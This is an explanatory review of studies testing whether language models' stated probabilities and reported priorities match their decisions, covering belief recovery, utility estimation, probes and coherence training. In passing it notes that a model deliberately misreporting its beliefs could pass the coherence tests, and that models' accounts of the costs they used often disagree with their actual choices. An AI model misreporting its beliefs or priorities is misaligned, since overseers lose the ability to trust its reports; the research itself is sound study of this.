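If an agent bases its decisions on the probability it states, then once we know that probability, we should learn nothing more about the true condition from the decision. Suppose the umbrella agent said "30 percent" every morning but took the umbrella only after rainy forecasts. It would rain on 72 percent of the days with the umbrella and 16 percent of the days without it, so the agent would be using information that its stated probability left out. If the agent does decide using its stated probability, then as that probability rises, its decisions should also shift towards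 those that are better when the condition is present.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test, mostly by a small margin. Using the decision along with the stated probability to predict the true condition reduced the squared error by an average of 15 percent for Llama and about 5 or 6 percent for the other models. On the second test, nine combinations showed a clear shift in the right direction, and six were compatible with either a shift or none. Only Llama on the fever task clearly failed.

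Passing both tests would show only that a roughly rational agent with the stated probabilities could behave this way. Yamin and colleagues count agents that choose with some randomness or guard against the worst case as roughly rational, so passing wouldn't show that an agent maximizes expected utility. A model that deliberately misreported its beliefs could also pass.

A model might fail the first test only because the probability it states is a noisy measure of the belief that guides its decisions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, therefore treat the belief as a hidden number and each answer as an imperfect measurement of it. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf (in which players try to identify a hidden enemy) and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked the model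 16 questions about each case. Some questions called for a probability, and others for a decision with varied payoffs, such as a bet at given odds.

They then estimated the hidden number from one kind of answer and used it to predict the other kind. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80 to 95 percent of pairs of cases correctly, but less capable models were much harder to predict. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement. Stated probabilities were fairly good measurements of the hidden number, especially in capable models. This test gives better evidence than a single comparison because one number has to account for many different decisions, but it shows only that a capable model behaves as if it had one belief about each case.

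### Recovering utilities from decisions

An observer who has a stated probability for each case can infer an agent's utilities from its decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this for the same four models and medical tasks in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, estimating the penalties for a false alarm, a missed diagnosis and a deferral that best explained each model's decisions. Only the ratios between these penalties can be recovered, because multiplying all of them and the randomness in the choices by the same number leaves the predicted decisions unchanged.

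They then checked how often each model's decision was the best one given its stated probability and the recovered costs. For comparison, they repeated the check with the costs each model gave when asked what it had used.

| Model | Decisions that fit the recovered costs | Decisions that fit the costs the model reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82% | 24% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 75% | 58% |
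| DeepSeek-R1 | 73% | 41% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | 55% |

The recovered costs have an advantage here because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions. Some of the agreement is also easy to get, since in some settings models deferred almost every case, which a low cost of deferral explains. Even so, the table gives little reason to trust a model's own account of its priorities.

Telling a model which costs to use usually moved the costs recovered from its decisions in the right direction, though often too little or too much, and sometimes in the wrong direction. The resulting improvement correlated only moderately (0.56) with the improvement predicted by assuming the model adopted the stated costs exactly, but strongly (0.91) with the improvement predicted from the costs recovered from its new decisions. Changing the instructions therefore had much the same effect as changing the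 model's utilities while keeping its beliefs fixed.

The accuracy of the recovered costs depends on the accuracy of the stated probabilities. Adding random errors of about 10 percent to the probabilities changed the typical cost ratios by at most 2.5 percent. A consistent distortion would cause a larger error. In a choice between two diagnoses, if a model's stated odds were always half those it acted on, the recovered cost of a missed diagnosis relative to a false alarm would be twice the real one. Combined with the stated odds, those costs would still imply the same decisions, as with the two umbrella agents.

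### Measuring how closely choices follow expected utility

Real agents make mistakes, so it can be more useful to ask how closely an agent follows the rule than whether it does. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, measures this with a number α (alpha):

P(choose a) = exp(α × EU(a)) / Σ_b exp(α × EU(b))

where the sum runs over all available actions b and the utilities run from 0 to 1. On that scale, after a rainy forecast, taking the umbrella is worth 0.56 and leaving it 0.28. An agent with α = 0 chooses at random. With α = 2 it takes the umbrella 64 percent of the time, and with α = 10, 94 percent.

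In simulations, α could be estimated well even though beliefs and utilities could not be separated. Adding choices between lotteries with known probabilities should in principle reveal the utilities. But when Helzner replaced 25 of 50 simulated choices with choices of this kind, the uncertainty about the utilities shrank by less than 1 percent. A method that would work with unlimited data may therefore reveal little in an experiment of realistic size.

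Helzner applied the measure to two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models chose which insurance claims to investigate and which gambles to take on urns like Ellsberg's. Each model made about 300 choices at each of five settings of *temperature*, which controls how random its output is. The table shows how much α changed per unit of temperature, with 90 percent intervals.

| Model | Insurance claims | Urn gambles |
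|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −24.6 (−52.4 to −6.7) | −38.4 (−72.1 to −10.0) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −2.9 (−42.9 to 30.8) | −15.0 (−52.2 to 19.6) |

GPT-4o followed expected utility less closely at higher temperatures. On the urns, its α fell from about 110 to 52. With that drop, it would choose the better of two gambles whose expected utilities differ by 0.02 74 percent of the time instead of 90 percent. The results for Claude are inconclusive. On the insurance task, the experiment could reliably detect only a slope of about 36 or more, so it would probably have missed an effect as large as GPT-4o's.

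These values don't measure rationality in general. Helzner's method infers a model's beliefs from its choices, so a model that avoided options with unknown chances could look as if it had pessimistic beliefs and maximised expected utility well. The values also apply to the whole procedure, in which the model first wrote an assessment of each option and then chose among the assessments.

### Whether the stated belief drives the action

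In both medical studies, the researchers asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, so neither answer could influence the other. If the two agree, it is because both come from the same evidence and the same model, not because the stated probability caused the decision. To find out whether a belief causes an action, one has to change the belief and see whether the action changes.

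Yamin and colleagues came close to doing this when they put a probability into the prompt for the decision, but this changed more than the model's belief. When they gave each model the probability it had stated earlier, 85 to 100 percent of its decisions fitted the recovered costs, but those costs had also changed, and the models acted as if deferring had a higher cost. When they supplied the correct probabilities instead, the improvement in decisions did not match the improvement predicted from better beliefs alone (the correlation was −0.26).

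In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, move through a grid in which it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They trained *probes*, which are small classifiers, to read the model's position and other facts from its internal activity. They also used its moves to infer how much it valued each position, a method called *inverse reinforcement learning*.

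Their *belief–action gap* is the expected utility of the best action minus that of the action taken, both calculated from the decoded belief. If the umbrella agent left its umbrella at home after a rainy forecast, the gap would be 56 − 28 = 28. Perfect knowledge of the weather would add another 22.4 by raising the best expected utility from 56 to 78.4. The sum, 50.4, is the agent's average loss compared with someone who knows the weather. The table gives the same quantities for the model's 3,194 decisions, before and after it reasoned in text.

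| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| total expected loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |

After reasoning, the model's moves matched its decoded beliefs better, although those beliefs had become less precise. In states not seen in training, the probes identified the exact position 35 percent of the time before reasoning and 13 percent afterwards.

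The size of the gap is less certain than these figures suggest. The inferred values predicted only 29 percent of new moves before reasoning and 45 percent after it. Random guessing among the four directions would get 25 percent right. If the inferred values are wrong, a gap could appear even if the model acted perfectly on its beliefs. The researchers also fitted the values separately for the two stages, so the two gaps may not be on quite the same scale.

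The interventions are more informative. When Okcu and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with text from a different decision, the model favoured the move that matched the borrowed text, with an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67. Probes could also detect how settled the choice was from the model's internal activity. But when the researchers edited that activity to produce a particular move, they succeeded only 3.6 percent of the time, no more often than with a random edit. The information a probe detects may therefore not control the action, although other edits might have worked better.

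The model's reports about its surroundings also did little to explain changes in its preferred move. That move changed 682 times during reasoning, but at least one of six reported facts switched between correct and incorrect in only 14 of those cases. In three cases the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. A stated belief is therefore best treated as evidence about what drives an agent's action. It can be good evidence, as in Smolin and Wilder's results, even when the statement does not cause the action.

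### Training a model to decide coherently

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tried to teach the rule to six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. They wrote 200 cases from 20 datasets, about topics such as loans, illnesses and students dropping out. Each case offered two actions, and the losses from the two possible errors set a threshold, as the umbrella's loss and gain do. They varied the losses and described them in eight ways, for example as an insurance purchase or a bet.

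Before training, when the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same answer. Their probabilities also shifted by 0.16 to 0.24 beyond random variation when they saw the payoffs, although the evidence was the same. The researchers then trained each model to repeat the probability it had given before seeing any payoffs and to choose the best action given that probability. Some versions learned to give short answers and others to write out the calculation.

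Short-answer training reduced both errors in every model. The shift in probabilities fell to between 0.02 and 0.12, and was two to three times larger in new subject areas than in familiar ones. The decision rule carried over almost fully to new areas, but less well to new kinds of payoff. When training had left out a class of payoff descriptions, 16 to 43 percent of decisions in that class still contradicted the stated probability. Of the models that wrote out the calculation, the three best had error rates below 2 percent on familiar descriptions. On new classes, however, three of the six did worse than they had when asked to reason step by step before training. They seem to have learned to handle particular kinds of problem better than they learned the general rule.

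In another test, the researchers replaced one or both costs with irrelevant text. No threshold exists without both costs, so the model should decline to choose, and a model that had only learned to produce an action would fail. Untrained models giving short answers correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in 11 to 43 percent of cases. After training, the smallest Gemma model did so in 85 percent of cases and the other models in at least 93 percent.

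Yamin and colleagues trained the models for coherence, not accuracy, so a trained model can act consistently on a badly wrong probability. The model also gives its probability and action together, so it could adjust the probability to suit the action. Comparing the probability with the one it gave earlier only partly guards against this.

### What good decisions reveal about an agent's model

A thermostat keeps a room warm without any model of how heating works. But if someone connected it to an air conditioner, it would respond to cold by making the room colder. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, uses this example to introduce a theorem about agents that continue to do well after such changes. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an observer can recover an approximate causal model of the environment from the choices of such an agent. The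 theorem concerns causal influence diagrams, whose arrows represent causes, and has four main conditions:

- The observer knows the agent's utility function.
- The agent's decision affects its utility directly but does not change the other variables that its utility depends on.
- The agent faces a large family of interventions and knows which one is in force. Each intervention changes how some variable gets its value or hides some of the agent's observations.
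- Under every intervention, the agent's expected utility is at most δ below the best achievable.

The theorem holds for almost all such diagrams, except in coincidental cases such as exact ties. The error in the recovered model shrinks to zero as δ does. If δ is zero, the agent's choices determine exactly which variables influence its utility, how those variables are connected, and their joint distribution.

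The umbrella problem shows how the proof works. Suppose the observer hides the forecast and tells the agent that the day will be made wet with probability α (here just a probability, not Helzner's measure) and otherwise left to nature. If p is the natural chance of rain, the day will be wet with probability α + (1 − α)p. The observer raises α until the agent switches to taking the umbrella, which happens when this probability reaches 8/15. If the switch comes at α = 1/3, then

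p = (8/15 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 0.3

so the observer has recovered the entry in the Weather table. Further interventions, with the forecast visible or altered, give equations for the rest of the model.

The calculation depends on knowing the threshold. If the agent's utilities put it at 0.4 instead of 8/15, the same switch would imply a 0.1 chance of rain. Levine notes that an observer cannot recover both an agent's goal and its model from behaviour without further assumptions. The theorem also assumes that the observer can query the agent's policy exactly and as often as necessary. How many ordinary observations would be enough is an open problem. The theorem does not show how the agent represents the model internally, or whether it does.

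### Whether behaviour can reveal a goal

Richens and Everitt take the agent's goal as given. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no objective measurement can determine what an agent wants. One proposal they criticise is a measure from MacDermott, Everitt and others (2024). By this measure, an agent is directed towards a goal to the extent that one can predict its behaviour well by assuming it pursues that goal.

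Their main objection is that a goal can always be described more specifically. A mouse that heads for a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese or relief from hunger. The umbrella agent may want to stay dry or only to protect its suit. An observer could distinguish these two goals by watching whether it takes its umbrella when it goes out in old clothes on a wet day, but other descriptions would still fit. Sometimes behaviour reveals nothing about the goal. In a maze without cheese, every route is equally good for finding cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as searching. With two mice, what each should do depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become too large.

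Looking inside the agent may not help either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to identify the task from a network's weights, but the classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about larger systems, because a different classifier might have succeeded and the researchers knew nothing about how these networks stored what they had learned.

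The objection about finer descriptions seems right, and it extends the problem of the two umbrella agents. No finite record of behaviour can single out one utility function. But once an observer has specified some beliefs and utilities, whether they predict the agent's next decisions is a matter of fact, and Smolin and Wilder's test on held-out answers measures something like this. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful, but say they describe how well a model fits a system rather than a property of the system itself. Some philosophers would reply that there is no further property to find, because having beliefs and goals just means behaving in a way that those beliefs and goals predict well.
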